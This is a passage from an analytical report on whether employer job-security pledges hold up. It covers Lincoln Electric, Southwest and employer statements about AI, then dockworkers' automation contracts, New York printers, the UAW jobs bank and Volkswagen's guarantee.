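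People outside the guarantee fared worse. Lincoln cut the number of temporary and contract workers, reviewed the jobs of employees with less than three years' service and reduced headcount at its foreign subsidiaries. It expected its global workforce to shrink by more than 10%. The Ohio workers' security therefore depended partly on cuts among workers without that protection.

Lincoln can afford to keep its covered workers in a slump because their pay falls with demand. Most of them earn piece rates (a fixed sum for each item they make) plus a bonus that depends on the company's profits. In 2022, a very good year, the average employee earned $55,970 in base pay and about $37,500 in bonus. If the working week fell from 40 hours to 30 and the bonus disappeared, that employee would earn about $42,000, and Lincoln would have cut its spending on pay by 55% without dismissing anyone. Lincoln has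 in fact paid some bonus every year since 1934. An employer that pays fixed salaries has no comparable way to save money without layoffs or a negotiated pay cut.

Lincoln's pledge was also easier to keep because its downturns were temporary. Demand for welding equipment rises and falls with the economy, so a company that keeps trained workers through a recession will probably need them again. In 2020 Lincoln got through the pandemic with shorter hours, unpaid voluntary leave and transfers between departments, and its total employment fell by less than 3%. Lincoln says that when orders came back faster than expected, it could deliver products that competitors couldn't. By contrast, the demand for mainframe staff that IBM lost in the early 1990s was not coming back.

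Lincoln also went into the 2009 slump with over $275 million in cash and no net debt, so lenders could not force it to lay people off. Employees own about half of the shares, according to Sharplin and colleagues, and this may partly protect the company from investors who want layoffs.

The guarantee has hardly spread, even within Lincoln. Colvin reports that the company has closed sites in Europe and laid off workers at businesses it acquired, including a French welding business in 2017. Lincoln does not count the latter as layoffs because it says the previous owner had hired too many people. Some countries restrict the performance pay that the system depends on.

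The promise also covers only layoffs caused by a lack of business, not jobs lost to machines, although Lincoln has avoided layoffs for any reason at its original American factories. The company can't lower a piece rate because a worker has become faster, but it can if it introduces a more efficient machine. A welder might therefore keep her job after a robot arrives but earn less for each part.

### Southwest and the end of a 53-year record

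Southwest Airlines had a practice of avoiding layoffs, but no written guarantee like Lincoln's. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when other airlines made mass layoffs, Southwest's employees gave back part of their salaries, according to McGraw Hill's *Southwest Airlines Lays Off Employees for the First Time* (2025). As at Lincoln, workers accepted less money to avoid layoffs.

In February 2025, Southwest Airlines announced that it would cut 1,750 jobs, 15% of its corporate workforce. *Southwest Airlines prepares its first sweeping layoffs ever* (Veiga, 2025) describes these as the airline's first major layoffs. CBS News' *Dallas-based Southwest Airlines announces mass layoffs, cutting 15% of corporate workforce* quotes the chief executive, Bob Jordan, calling the decision "unprecedented in our 53-year history". Most of those affected stopped work immediately but kept their salary and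 benefits until late April.

Southwest was in less danger than in 2001. It had just reported record revenue (Shibu, 2025, *‘Unprecedented in Our 53-Year History’*), although its profits were weak. But labour costs were now rising, and activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, wanted better results. The airline expected to save $210 million in 2025, or $120,000 for each job it eliminated.

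Southwest fits Shleifer and Summers' argument better than IBM does. The same chief executive stayed in charge, but shareholders who had no part in the old understanding gained influence over him. Southwest's problem in 2025 was its costs, which also matters because employees might give up pay for a few months to get through an emergency but have less reason to do it indefinitely to raise profits.

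The layoffs did not include pilots or flight attendants. Their unions may have helped them, but Southwest had a strong reason to spare them anyway because it can't fly without crews.

### The companies that nobody remembers

Lincoln is famous partly because its policy survived. Lists of companies that have never had layoffs leave out those that promised to avoid layoffs and broke the promise, or that went bankrupt while keeping it. CFO Brew's (2023) list includes Publix, an American supermarket chain that dates from 1930 and has more than 250,000 employees. A similar list could have included Southwest in 2024 or IBM in 1985, but both later laid off workers.

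Nobody can work out a success rate for no-layoff policies from Lincoln and Publix without knowing how many companies tried them. Suppose 100 companies adopted such a policy in 1958, and each had a 3% chance of dropping it each year, regardless of how well it was designed. About 14 would still have it in 2023. Journalists could visit those 14 and find a strong culture, loyal employees and a founder with firm principles, but the other 86 might have had these too.

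Publix also sells groceries, which people keep buying in recessions, so its clean record may reflect steady demand more than commitment. Lincoln is better evidence because it has come through slumps in which many manufacturers laid people off, and its measures are documented. It is reasonable to think that flexible hours and pay helped, but this does not show that other employers could copy them. Christopher Mapes, Lincoln's chief executive in 2023, received a request to explain the system every three or four months, but the company knew of nobody who had adopted all of it.

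### What employers have said about AI

The clearest AI pledge comes from Zerodha, an online stockbroker in Bangalore. Its chief executive, Nithin Kamath, published the company's new internal policy on 12 May 2023, according to *CEO vows not to ‘fire anyone because of A.I.’* (Mollman, 2023). Zerodha promised not to "fire anyone on the team just because" it had introduced technology "that makes an earlier job redundant". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had recently said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of IBM's back-office jobs over five years.

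Kamath's promise rules out only dismissals caused by AI, and the words "just because" narrow it further. Zerodha could dismiss someone whose job AI had taken if it also had another reason, such as a fall in trading. The policy protects people already on the team and does not oblige the company to replace anyone who leaves. It has no end date, but Kamath's reasons suggest that he had a transition in mind. He urged companies that could afford it to "give their teams that helped build the business time to adapt". Outsiders would struggle to recognise a breach, so the pledge is best treated as untested.

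In September 2025 Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, said it planned to keep its worldwide headcount at about 2.1 million for the next three years, even as its chief executive, Doug McMillon, said AI would change "literally every job". The plan resembles an outcome clause because it concerns the number of jobs rather than the reason for cutting them, but Walmart promised nothing to any particular employee and expected the mix of jobs to change. The roughly 1,500 corporate jobs it cut in May 2025 were fewer than one in a thousand of its total, so it could make similar cuts again and keep its headcount steady by hiring delivery drivers. John Furner succeeded McMillon in February 2026, so McMillon will not be in charge when the three years end in 2028.

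IKEA did more despite promising even less. It retrained its call-centre workers, as described earlier, without committing to keep them. The 850 job losses reported at the end of 2026 came with lower sales and store closures, so they don't show that IKEA broke a promise.

In April 2025 Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced that it would become "AI-first", phase out contractors and approve new hires only where a team could not automate the work, according to HR Brew's *Companies and executives are addressing headcount woes associated with AI adoption*. After a public backlash, the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote in May: "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do". He added that the company was still hiring at the same speed. This softened the company's tone towards employees but gave no new protection to the contractors it had said it would phase out. Von Ahn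 changed his message within about a month because of criticism, and he could presumably change it again if investors complained.

In July 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said that AI "augments people" and that he was not sure it replaced them. By early September he was saying, in a remark quoted by Axios, that AI had helped him cut customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Salesforce said that it had moved hundreds of support workers into other roles and no longer needed to fill support vacancies. That leaves most of the 4,000 jobs unexplained, and it isn't clear how many people the company dismissed. Benioff broke no promise, because in July he had only given his opinion of what AI does, so support workers who took comfort from it had no commitment to hold him to.

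The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the only employer in this section that reversed its cuts. In July 2025 it told 45 customer-service workers that their jobs were redundant after it introduced an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank apologised, let the workers keep their jobs and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

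The bank had not promised these workers anything, so its reversal is not an example of a pledge that held. It reversed the decision because it still needed them and because a union was ready to prove that before an outside body. If the voice bot had worked as well as the bank first claimed, the union would have had a much weaker case. Backing down was also cheap, because only 45 jobs were involved at a bank with tens of thousands of employees.

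Meta, the owner of Facebook, reassured its remaining staff in 2026 only after a large round of layoffs. *The AI layoff panic is built on a false premise* (Workman, 2026) reports that Meta had announced it would lay off 8,000 people on 20 May. An employer can offer an assurance at that point without giving up much, because it has just made the cuts it wanted. Meta had also begun recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks to train AI models to use computers, so the people who stayed were helping to build systems that might later do parts of their work. The assurance is less than seven months old, so it is too recent to judge.

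### What separates the promises that held

| Employer | What it promised or said | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "Full employment" as a company practice | More than 100,000 jobs went through voluntary exits, then layoffs began in 1993 | Abandoned |
| Lincoln Electric | No layoffs for lack of business in its Ohio factories after three years' service | Shorter hours, lower pay and transfers in 1982, 2009 and 2020 | Kept as of 2023 |
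| Southwest Airlines | A practice of avoiding layoffs | Eliminated 1,750 corporate jobs in 2025 | Ended |
| Zerodha | No dismissals "just because" of new technology (2023) | No end date, and breaches would be hard to see | Untested |
| Walmart | A plan for flat headcount over three years (2025) | Runs until 2028 | Untested |
| IKEA | Retraining, with no promise about jobs | Retrained 8,500 people, later cut jobs as sales fell | Retraining carried out |
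| Duolingo | An "AI-first" plan, then reassurance to employees (2025) | Softened its message within about a month | Plan partly withdrawn |
| Salesforce | An opinion that AI augments people (2025) | Support staff fell by about 4,000 | No promise to break |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | No promise | Reversed 45 job cuts in 2025 after a union challenge | Cuts withdrawn |
| Meta | Reassurance after 8,000 layoffs (2026) | Less than seven months old | Too recent to judge |

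These ten employers are a small, non-random sample, listed because they are large or because reporters wrote about them. Several never made a promise in any strict sense. Only IBM, Lincoln and Southwest have records long enough to include serious pressure, and we can infer almost nothing about the odds for employers in general from one success out of three.

Still, the difference between Lincoln and IBM is informative because both companies took their policies seriously and spent money on them. Lincoln's workers had accepted in advance a cheaper alternative to layoffs, which the company used in temporary slumps. IBM's alternatives were retraining and generous payments to leave. Retraining works only if there are other jobs to fill, and the payments made the company smaller without saving anyone's job. Similarly, IKEA kept its call-centre workers when it had profitable work to give them.

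The written terms seem to have mattered less. Lincoln can cancel its plan on six months' notice, but its guarantee outlasted those of companies just as proud of their traditions. Precise terms may still have helped by making a breach easy to recognise. A worker who gets 28 hours in a week knows that Lincoln has broken its word, whereas IBM could spend years pressing people to leave and still maintain that it had laid nobody off.

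AI could put an employer in IBM's position more easily than in Lincoln's, because automated work usually doesn't come back when the economy recovers. Suppose AI permanently did half the work in a factory with Lincoln's rules. Cutting everyone from 40 hours to the guaranteed 30 would offset half of the lost work, and the factory would have to shrink its workforce by a third to offset the rest without layoffs. If it hired nobody and 4% of its workers left each year, roughly the upper limit that Sharplin and colleagues give for established Lincoln employees, this would take about ten years. Until then, the factory would be paying for hours it didn't need, and its workers would earn three-quarters of their normal base pay.

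## Did dockworkers' automation agreements protect their jobs?

American dockworkers and their employers have bargained over labour-saving machines since the 1950s, so their contracts have been tested for far longer than any promise about AI. The best-known agreement, on the West Coast, protected the regular workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), the number of union longshoremen, clerks and foremen there fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. But employers had agreed not to lay off fully registered men because of higher productivity, and limits on recruitment softened the effect on regular workers. Trade was also growing quickly, which made the promise much cheaper for employers to keep.

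### What each side gave up in 1960

The agreement was between the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) and the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators. It covered ports from Bellingham, near the Canadian border, to San Diego (Waterfront Action, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*). Its text, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), begins by letting employers "change methods of work" and "utilize labor-saving devices", and freeing them from having to hire men they didn't need.

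These were large concessions. Employers had customarily assigned eight men to each ship's hold, with four resting while the other four worked. They could now assign four, plus two more when men unloaded cargo by hand or four more when they loaded it by hand. The 2,100-pound limit on many loads now applied only where men still built and moved the loads in the old way. Dockworkers also lost the right to unstack cargo that arrived on a pallet and restack it before it went aboard. The union kept a ban on "speed up", but the memorandum defines this as too heavy a workload for an individual, so extra output from a machine did not count.

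If the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employer could use its own number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure and, if necessary, to an arbitrator. The men had to keep working in the meantime unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. An employer could therefore start using a new machine at once.

In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund they would run jointly with the union. With $1.5 million they had already set aside, this came to $29 million. Part of the fund paid for early retirement, death and disability benefits. The rest backed a guarantee that workers would be paid for a certain number of hours a week, later set at 35.

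The guarantee covered only a closed group of workers, "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition". It applied only when hours fell because of the new methods, not when trade declined. Employers had promised a fixed $5 million a year, and workers bore the risk that it would not be enough. If it was too little to pay everyone in full, the fund would reduce all guarantees and benefits in proportion.

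The penalties were one-sided too. If the union struck in breach of the agreement or ignored an arbitrator's ruling, employers could cut their payments to the fund by up to $13,650 a day. That is about one day's share of $5 million, so a coastwide stoppage could cost the fund that day's entire payment. The memorandum sets no similar daily penalty for employers that broke the rules, and the union would have had to pursue a grievance.

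### Why nobody drew on the pay guarantee

The guarantee depended on why a man's earnings had fallen, so in 1961 the two sides agreed on a formula for distinguishing the causes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a man could draw the guarantee only if his recent earnings were below a ceiling, initially $4,800 over twelve benefit periods of about four weeks each. If his port was handling less cargo than in 1959 and 1960, the fund multiplied his earnings by the ratio of the old tonnage to the new before comparing them with the ceiling.

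Suppose a port's traffic had fallen from 1 million tons a year to 800,000. The ratio would be 1.25, so the fund would treat a man who had earned $4,000 as if he had earned $5,000, which would put him over the ceiling and leave him with nothing. At a port where tonnage had held steady, a man with the same earnings would have passed this test. The formula avoided arguments about why each man was short of work, but it was crude. If a shipping line moved its cargo to a better-equipped port, tonnage at the port it left would fall, and the men there would lose protection even though machines were part of the reason for the fall.

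The formula made no difference, because the fund spent none of the $13 million set aside for the guarantee between 1961 and 1966. At the end of 1966 it paid the money out as a bonus of about $1,223 to each fully registered man who had stayed throughout that period. Because the fund was jointly run, the workers received the money even though the loss it insured against had not happened.

Growing trade was probably the main reason. Air Freight News (2023), in an article about Lincoln Fairley's history of the agreement, attributes the West Coast's success in the 1960s to trade with Asia as well as to the union's acceptance of machines. By 1965 employers seem to have been more worried about a shortage of men than a surplus. They asked for changes to days off and holidays to ensure a full workforce, and under that year's settlement longshoremen who held second jobs could be removed from the register.

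A rough calculation shows how much growth in tonnage may have mattered. The workforce shrank by an average of 2.1% a year between 1958 and 1975. At that rate it would lose 11% in five and a half years. If output per hour rose by 30% over those five and a half years, a figure chosen only for illustration, tonnage would have to grow by about 16% for the remaining men to keep their hours. With no growth in tonnage, a man who had worked 35 hours a week would work about 30.

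The fund could not have made up that difference. At $1,223 each, $13 million is enough for about 10,600 people, which comes to $222 a year each over five and a half years. The plan's $4,800 ceiling implies an hourly wage of about $2.86, so the fund could have paid each man for another hour and a half a week, when he was nearly five hours short. The trustees would have had to find money elsewhere or cut the guarantee by about two-thirds. The 1960 agreement is therefore good evidence that attrition can work while business is growing, but the pay guarantee was never tested.

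### The renewal, the strike and a second guarantee

In 1966 the employers first offered to put half of the wages they saved by removing work restrictions into a new fund, but the two sides settled on a fixed $6.9 million a year for five years. The fixed sum gave the union certainty, but it meant that employers' payments did not rise with productivity, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes rose most steeply in the late 1960s, as containers spread.

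The new agreement relied even more on persuading older men to leave. A man with 25 years' service could collect $13,000 on retiring at 63, up from $7,920. He lost $83.33 for each month he worked after that, up to $3,000. Members ratified the deal, but four of the larger ports, including Seattle and Portland, voted against it.

This time the fund was on course to run out of money by June 1971, and the trustees held up death and disability claims made after mid-May 1970 until they knew how much would be left. The union estimated the shortfall at about $890,000. Employers covered it only as part of a strike settlement.

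That strike began on 1 July 1971, the day after the contract expired, and was the first along the whole coast in 23 years. The Bureau's 1974 *Wage Chronology* supplement identifies containers as the central issue. Longshoremen did not handle the contents of containers packed at inland warehouses, so work that had belonged to the ILWU was going to members of another union, the Teamsters. About 15,000 workers closed the ports for a total of 134 days.

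The February 1972 settlement included a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered (Class A) men. Class B men, who were on probation and had been excluded from the 1960 guarantee, were now guaranteed 18 hours. Casual workers, who were unregistered, still had no guarantee. They and the people the ports never recruited bore much of the burden of protecting the regular workforce.

The Bureau's account of the 1972 plan lists no exclusion for falling trade, so men no longer had to be short of work because of machines to receive payments. Employers limited their risk by capping the total at $5.2 million a year, or about $350 for each of the 15,000 workers. From 1973, the plan could spend only one fifty-second of its annual budget in a week. If claims exceeded that amount, the plan cut every payment by the same percentage, although men could recover some of the loss later in the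 quarter if claims were lower in other weeks.

Employers raised their yearly contribution to $6 million in 1973 and to $10.5 million in 1975, which suggests that men were by then making substantial use of the guarantee. Employers also added a condition that a man at a port with little work would lose his guarantee if he refused a transfer to a busier one. The 1973 contract allowed the registered workforce to shrink only through normal attrition, unless both sides agreed to a reduction because of unusual circumstances.

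Another part of the 1972 settlement failed because companies that had not signed it objected. Employers had agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that non-ILWU workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, and a federal judge ruled against the payment in May 1972, the day after the union and employers announced that the settlement was in force. When the two sides turned to an older rule reserving some container work for the ILWU, a judge ruled against that as well. Even a willing employer may be unable to keep a promise about who does the work if a court finds that the promise unlawfully takes business from others.

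### Royalties and guaranteed income in the East

East Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). Their first protection against containers came in November 1960, a month after the West Coast deal, when three arbitrators in New York ordered employers to pay into a fund for every ton in a container that non-ILA workers had loaded or unloaded away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ones and $1 on ships built or converted mainly for containers. Either side could later ask for a different rate by showing that containers were destroying more or fewer jobs than expected.

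Employers still pay this container royalty. The award is an appendix to the *Master Contract* (2024) between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for the employers. The contract covers ports from Maine to Texas. The original royalty remains $1 a ton, although American prices have risen more than tenfold since 1960. Later royalties and assessments bring the usual total to $5.60 a ton, which pays for cash bonuses, health care and other benefits.

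The royalty gives dockworkers a share in the growth of container traffic, but it does little to save any particular job. An employer pays the same royalty per ton whether ten people or five move the container, so it keeps everything it saves by replacing the other five.

New York's dockworkers also won a guaranteed annual income in the 1960s, in exchange for smaller work gangs. Employers promised eligible men 1,600 hours' pay a year from 1966 and later raised this to 2,080 hours, a full working year. Men who reported for work and found none were still paid. This was closer to an outcome clause than the West Coast guarantee of 1960, because a man did not have to show that a machine had taken his hours. The New York guarantee made surplus workers expensive, so employers had good reason to want as few men as possible to qualify.

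### A clause without an arbitrator

USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* (2018) looks very strict on automation. It barred employers from using fully automated equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and from introducing semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections for workers. If local talks failed, the question went to a joint committee, then to a panel of four, and finally to the same four people with an outside adviser. These stages took up to 165 days. The procedure did not end in arbitration, so the union could in principle block a machine indefinitely.

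In practice, the union had struggled to keep machines out of ports. The main dispute was over rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard and do part of the work without an operator. Cello Square's *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* reports that the union failed to keep them out of two ports under three successive contracts. Virginia had used them since 2007 and New York–New Jersey since 2014. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says that employers kept expanding technology that eliminated jobs, despite the protections in force.

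An employer's duty to give notice of new technology is also of limited value if the union has to discover for itself that the employer has installed it. In June 2024 the ILA called off talks on a new contract, saying that the shipping company Maersk and its terminal business, APM Terminals, were using an automatic gate at Mobile, Alabama, to process lorries without ILA labour. APM Terminals replied that it was complying fully with the contract. The dispute was partly about whether the contract covered such gates, which its negotiators may not have had in mind, but the union was also objecting to a system already in use.

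The union's most effective response was a strike from 1 to 3 October 2024. Fortune (2024) lists automated gates, cranes and driverless trucks among the technologies its members wanted protection from. The strike ended with a tentative pay rise of 62% over six years, but the two sides postponed the question of automation until January.

### What changed in 2025

Members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) ratified a new contract on 25 February 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025), and it runs until September 2030. The union's president, Harold Daggett, said it provided "full protections against automation", as The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reported. But Railway Age's *Strike Averted, Again* quotes a CNN report that the contract "does allow for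 semi-automation", and the contract's text supports that reading.

| | Contract to 2024 | Contract to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned outright | Fully automated terminals and equipment | Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes |
| Other new technology | Both sides must agree | Both sides must agree, or an arbitrator decides |
| Timing | Employer gives notice of its plans | Employer must finish the procedure before buying anything |
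| Jobs affected | The parties must count them and provide similar hours elsewhere | No such requirement |
| Checking | No technology audits | Independent audit if the union asks for one |
| Charge for a violation | None specified for technology | $10,000 a day |

The union made substantial gains on enforcement. An employer must now describe a new system in writing, propose how many people will run it and certify that it has not already bought the system. The certification matters because an employer that has spent $50 million on cranes will fight much harder to use them than one that is still choosing. If an auditor finds a violation, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge an established violation, the union may withhold labour.

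The daily charge comes to $3.65 million a year, which is roughly the pay of 32 dockworkers on the current top rate of $54 an hour, or about $112,000 a year each before overtime and benefits. By the last year of the contract, when the top rate is $63, it will equal the pay of 28. A large terminal that could replace more people than that might find the charge worth paying, so the right to withhold labour is probably the stronger deterrent.

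In exchange, the union gave up its power to block semi-automated machines indefinitely. Talks, committee review and referral now take up to six months, unless both sides extend them, and then an arbitrator decides any remaining disputes. Employers may lose on staffing, but they are guaranteed a decision. Lloyd's List (2025) described the outcome as employers trading their automation demands for new language on technology, and that language is of some use to them. The arbitrator has no minimum headcount to enforce, only a general principle that management "shall protect the Master Contract workforce" while improving productivity.

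The wording of the outright ban has also become narrower. It now prohibits fully automated "container handling equipment", whereas the 2018 text said only "equipment". A gate like the one at Mobile handles lorries and paperwork, so it would arguably fall outside the ban and go through the approval procedure instead.

For new gantry cranes, the contract requires at least one operator per machine, but only while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number, which the union's national leadership and USMX must approve. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. The rule therefore secures some work at each new crane, but the terminal may still employ fewer people than before, since one crane may replace several older machines that each had a driver.

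Melissa Atkins, an employment lawyer, told Supply Chain Dive that conflict over automation and AI in the ports would continue after ratification. The contract has almost four years left to run, so most of the evidence on whether it protects jobs is still to come.

### Robotic terminals on the West Coast

West Coast employers have much more freedom to automate than those on the East Coast. The ILWU accepted robotic terminals in its 2008 contract and focused on securing the maintenance work. At the Long Beach Container Terminal in southern California, autonomous trucks and cranes "entirely replace human operators", according to Labor Notes. The East Coast ban rules out such a terminal.

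The current West Coast contract took effect on 1 July 2022, according to the Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2022). It sets the number of mechanics at automated terminals, and members shared a one-time bonus of $70 million for working through the pandemic. But S&P Global reported that the union had less success in offsetting the automation concessions it had made in earlier contracts. The clause about mechanics protects people with the right skills, so a crane driver benefits only if the employer retrains her and enough mechanics' jobs are available.

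The ILWU has mostly let employers choose their machines and bargained for money and for the work that remains, while the ILA has tried to keep certain machines out. Compliance with a ban on machines is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a crane has an operator, whereas a guarantee against job loss from new methods needs something like the tonnage formula of 1961. But a ban expires with the contract, so the union has to win it again each time.

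### Do the limits hold ports back?

Employers say the agreements protect jobs. During talks in November 2024, the employers' group USMX (2024) complained that the terms sought by the dockworkers' union, the ILA, would "move our industry backward" by restricting technology that some ports had used for nearly two decades. In *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), USMX described a terminal that could handle at most 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. After the terminal installed rail-mounted gantry cranes, its volume nearly doubled, and USMX said that hours worked rose by an equal amount.

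West Coast history gives the employers some support. Longshore productivity there rose sharply after 1960, once employers could drop the old rules on work gangs and cargo handling. Paying four men to rest while four others worked clearly raised the cost of moving cargo. It is harder to tell how much of the later gain came from the rule changes rather than the container, which transformed ports on both coasts. Air Freight News contrasts the West Coast's growth with that of eastern ports whose workers resisted automation, but trade with Asia would have favoured Pacific ports anyway.

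The case against today's limits is weaker than the case against the old gang rules, because the ILA's contract lets employers use a lot of technology as long as a person controls the crane. In an appendix, the union and employers agree that trained operators with cameras, sensors and anti-sway controls can work in stacks with containers only two inches apart, with precision "comparable to automation". This statement came from negotiation rather than a trial, but the employers did sign it.

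USMX's own example also gives its productivity argument less support than it seems to. If volume and hours both nearly doubled, each hour of work moved about as many containers as before. The cranes let the terminal fit more containers onto the same land, which is valuable in a crowded port, but did not reduce the labour needed per container. The terminal's dockworkers kept their jobs because the business grew, as on the West Coast in the 1960s. If some of the extra containers would otherwise have gone through neighbouring terminals, dockworkers there lost hours.

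## Do job guarantees survive when the business itself shrinks?

West Coast dockworkers never drew on the pay guarantee they won in 1960, because their ports were busy. Newspapers, American carmakers and Volkswagen made stronger promises and then faced falling sales, heavy losses or too many factories. Most managed to end the promise or reduce its cost without breaking a contract.

### Lifetime jobs for New York's printers

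For decades, the union of printers who set type for New York's daily papers had a "virtual veto over automation", the historian Freeman writes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*. In the early 1960s, publishers wanted more freedom to use punched paper tape, which let typesetting machines run without a printer at the keyboard. The dispute led to a strike and lockout that lasted 114 days. The 1963 settlement strictly limited use of the tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave the printers a share of the savings. Because the ban covered only layoffs caused by the tape, it did not protect printers whose jobs were cut because their paper lost readers.

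By 1974 the machines had improved and the newspaper unions were no longer united. When printers at the Daily News began a slowdown, managers locked them out and produced the paper without them. Eighteen days later the union signed an eleven-year contract with the News and the New York Times, and members ratified it by 1,009 votes to 41. All 1,800 regular printers and substitutes received lifetime job guarantees. In return, the papers could automate as much as they liked, ignore seniority when assigning and retraining printers, and shrink the workforce by attrition.

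The newspapers offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire, hoping to speed up departures. For a printer earning, say, $250 a week, that was ten weeks' pay, too little to tempt anyone with many working years left. They also gave each of the 1,800 printers six months of paid leave, 900 years in total, at a time when the composing rooms would soon have little work for them.

Freeman calls the job security that printers and longshoremen enjoyed "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism". New York's elevator operators had no such guarantee, and their numbers fell by 55% between 1950 and 1970 as passengers began pressing the buttons themselves. Their union won some severance pay, pensions and retraining but could not save the jobs.

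But the printers had given up the power that won them the guarantee, because a strike was no longer much of a threat once newspapers could publish without them. Their union survived only by merging with a larger one, and two decades later the Daily News and the New York Post attacked their unions fiercely. After 1974 the guarantee depended on contract law and on the papers' ability to pay. In 1992, when the Daily News was bankrupt, a federal appeals court allowed it to reject its printers' contract, including the lifetime guarantees, so that a new owner could buy it.

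### Buying out Detroit, threatening Boston

Newspapers in Detroit later offered $70,000 to printers with guaranteed jobs if they would retire. An offer like this treats the guarantee as the worker's property. He can refuse and keep his job, so the employer has to offer enough money for him to accept.

Workers at the Boston Globe had much less choice. In April 2009 the paper's owner, the New York Times Company, threatened to close it unless its unions accepted $20 million in savings. The company also wanted to end the lifetime job guarantees of about 190 members of the Newspaper Guild, the paper's largest union. Guild members rejected a first deal in June, by 277 votes to 265, and the company imposed a 23% pay cut. In July they accepted a second deal that included a much smaller pay cut and ended the guarantees.

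A threat of closure lowers the value of a job guarantee even before anyone gives it up. Suppose a lifetime guarantee is worth $200,000 to a worker if the newspaper survives and nothing if it closes. If refusing to give up the guarantee means a 60% chance of closure, the guarantee is worth only $80,000, and the worker may reasonably trade it for a better chance of keeping a job.

The Boston vote also shows that colleagues without a closed-group guarantee can outvote those who have one. In New York every printer had the guarantee, but in Boston only about 190 Guild members did, and 542 people voted in June. Even if all 190 had voted, the others would have outnumbered them by nearly two to one. Those others had good reason to give up their colleagues' guarantees to save their own pay. As members of a closed group retire, protecting the rest costs the employer less, but the group also has fewer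 votes.

### The carmakers' jobs bank

The United Auto Workers (UAW) won its jobs bank in 1984, when its members feared losing work to robots and outside suppliers. Workers whose jobs disappeared for those reasons stayed on the payroll at most or all of their usual pay. Some took classes or did community work, while others sat in a room waiting for a vacancy.

The bank began as a causal clause, since it excluded workers laid off because cars were not selling. From 1990, General Motors (GM) workers laid off for weak sales could also enter it after 36 weeks. This change brought the bank close to an outcome clause and made GM responsible for something it could not fully control. The cost of idle workers was supposed to push carmakers to find them useful work, but a company losing market share has few vacancies.

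By 2005 about 12,000 people were in the jobs banks of the three Detroit carmakers and the parts maker Delphi. Each cost roughly $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, or about $1.2 billion a year in total. In 2006 GM offered its workers up to $140,000 to leave and give up their retirement health care, and about 35,000 left through this and other offers. GM would recover a $140,000 payment in about 17 months if the worker would otherwise have stayed in the bank.

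The jobs bank ended when GM and Chrysler were close to collapse. In December 2008, as the companies asked Congress for loans, the UAW's president, Ron Gettelfinger, said the union would suspend it. When the government made loans to the companies later that month, it set a target of ending such payments, and both companies had closed their banks by early February 2009. Workers laid off after that received unemployment benefits, which the companies topped up for a limited time.

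By then the bank mattered more as a symbol than as an expense. Only about 3,500 people were still in it, and it cost around $350 million a year, while GM alone lost $30.9 billion in 2008. Ending the bank could not have saved GM, which went bankrupt in June 2009 anyway, but it helped politicians defend lending public money to companies that had been paying people not to work.

### Volkswagen's guarantee and its hidden penalty

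Volkswagen's guarantee dates from 1994, when the German carmaker moved to a four-day week to avoid mass layoffs. Workers gave up pay and benefits, and the company ruled out dismissals for business reasons. They also agreed that if the guarantee ended without a replacement, the old terms would return.

The Volkswagen Works Council's *VW ends core of collective wage agreement* (2024), a special issue of its employee newspaper, calls these old terms a "shadow wage agreement". They would have brought back a Christmas bonus, extra holiday pay, higher overtime rates and five minutes' rest every hour. Employees who joined before 2005 would have had to work one or two more hours a week, but the works council said the restored pay would be worth far more than the extra time.

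On 10 September 2024 Volkswagen gave notice that it was ending its job guarantee. Reuters' *Volkswagen scraps decades old German job security pact says union* (2024) described the guarantee as covering jobs at six German plants until 2029. But the works council calculated that the company could begin dismissals in July 2025. A worker who had relied on the 2029 date therefore had less than ten months of protection left, because Volkswagen could end the guarantee early by giving notice.

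The shadow agreement gave Volkswagen a strong reason to settle before July. But it would also have raised the cost of every worker who stayed, so if the company had gone ahead with dismissals without settling, it would have had a reason to dismiss even more people.

Volkswagen also wanted to close several plants and cut monthly pay by 10%, according to *Fragen und Antworten zum Volkswagen-Tarifabschluss vom 20. Dezember 2024* (2025), a guide to the settlement published by the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The union had asked for a 7% pay rise. After a series of warning strikes, the two sides reached a deal on 20 December 2024.

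### What workers paid for the new guarantee

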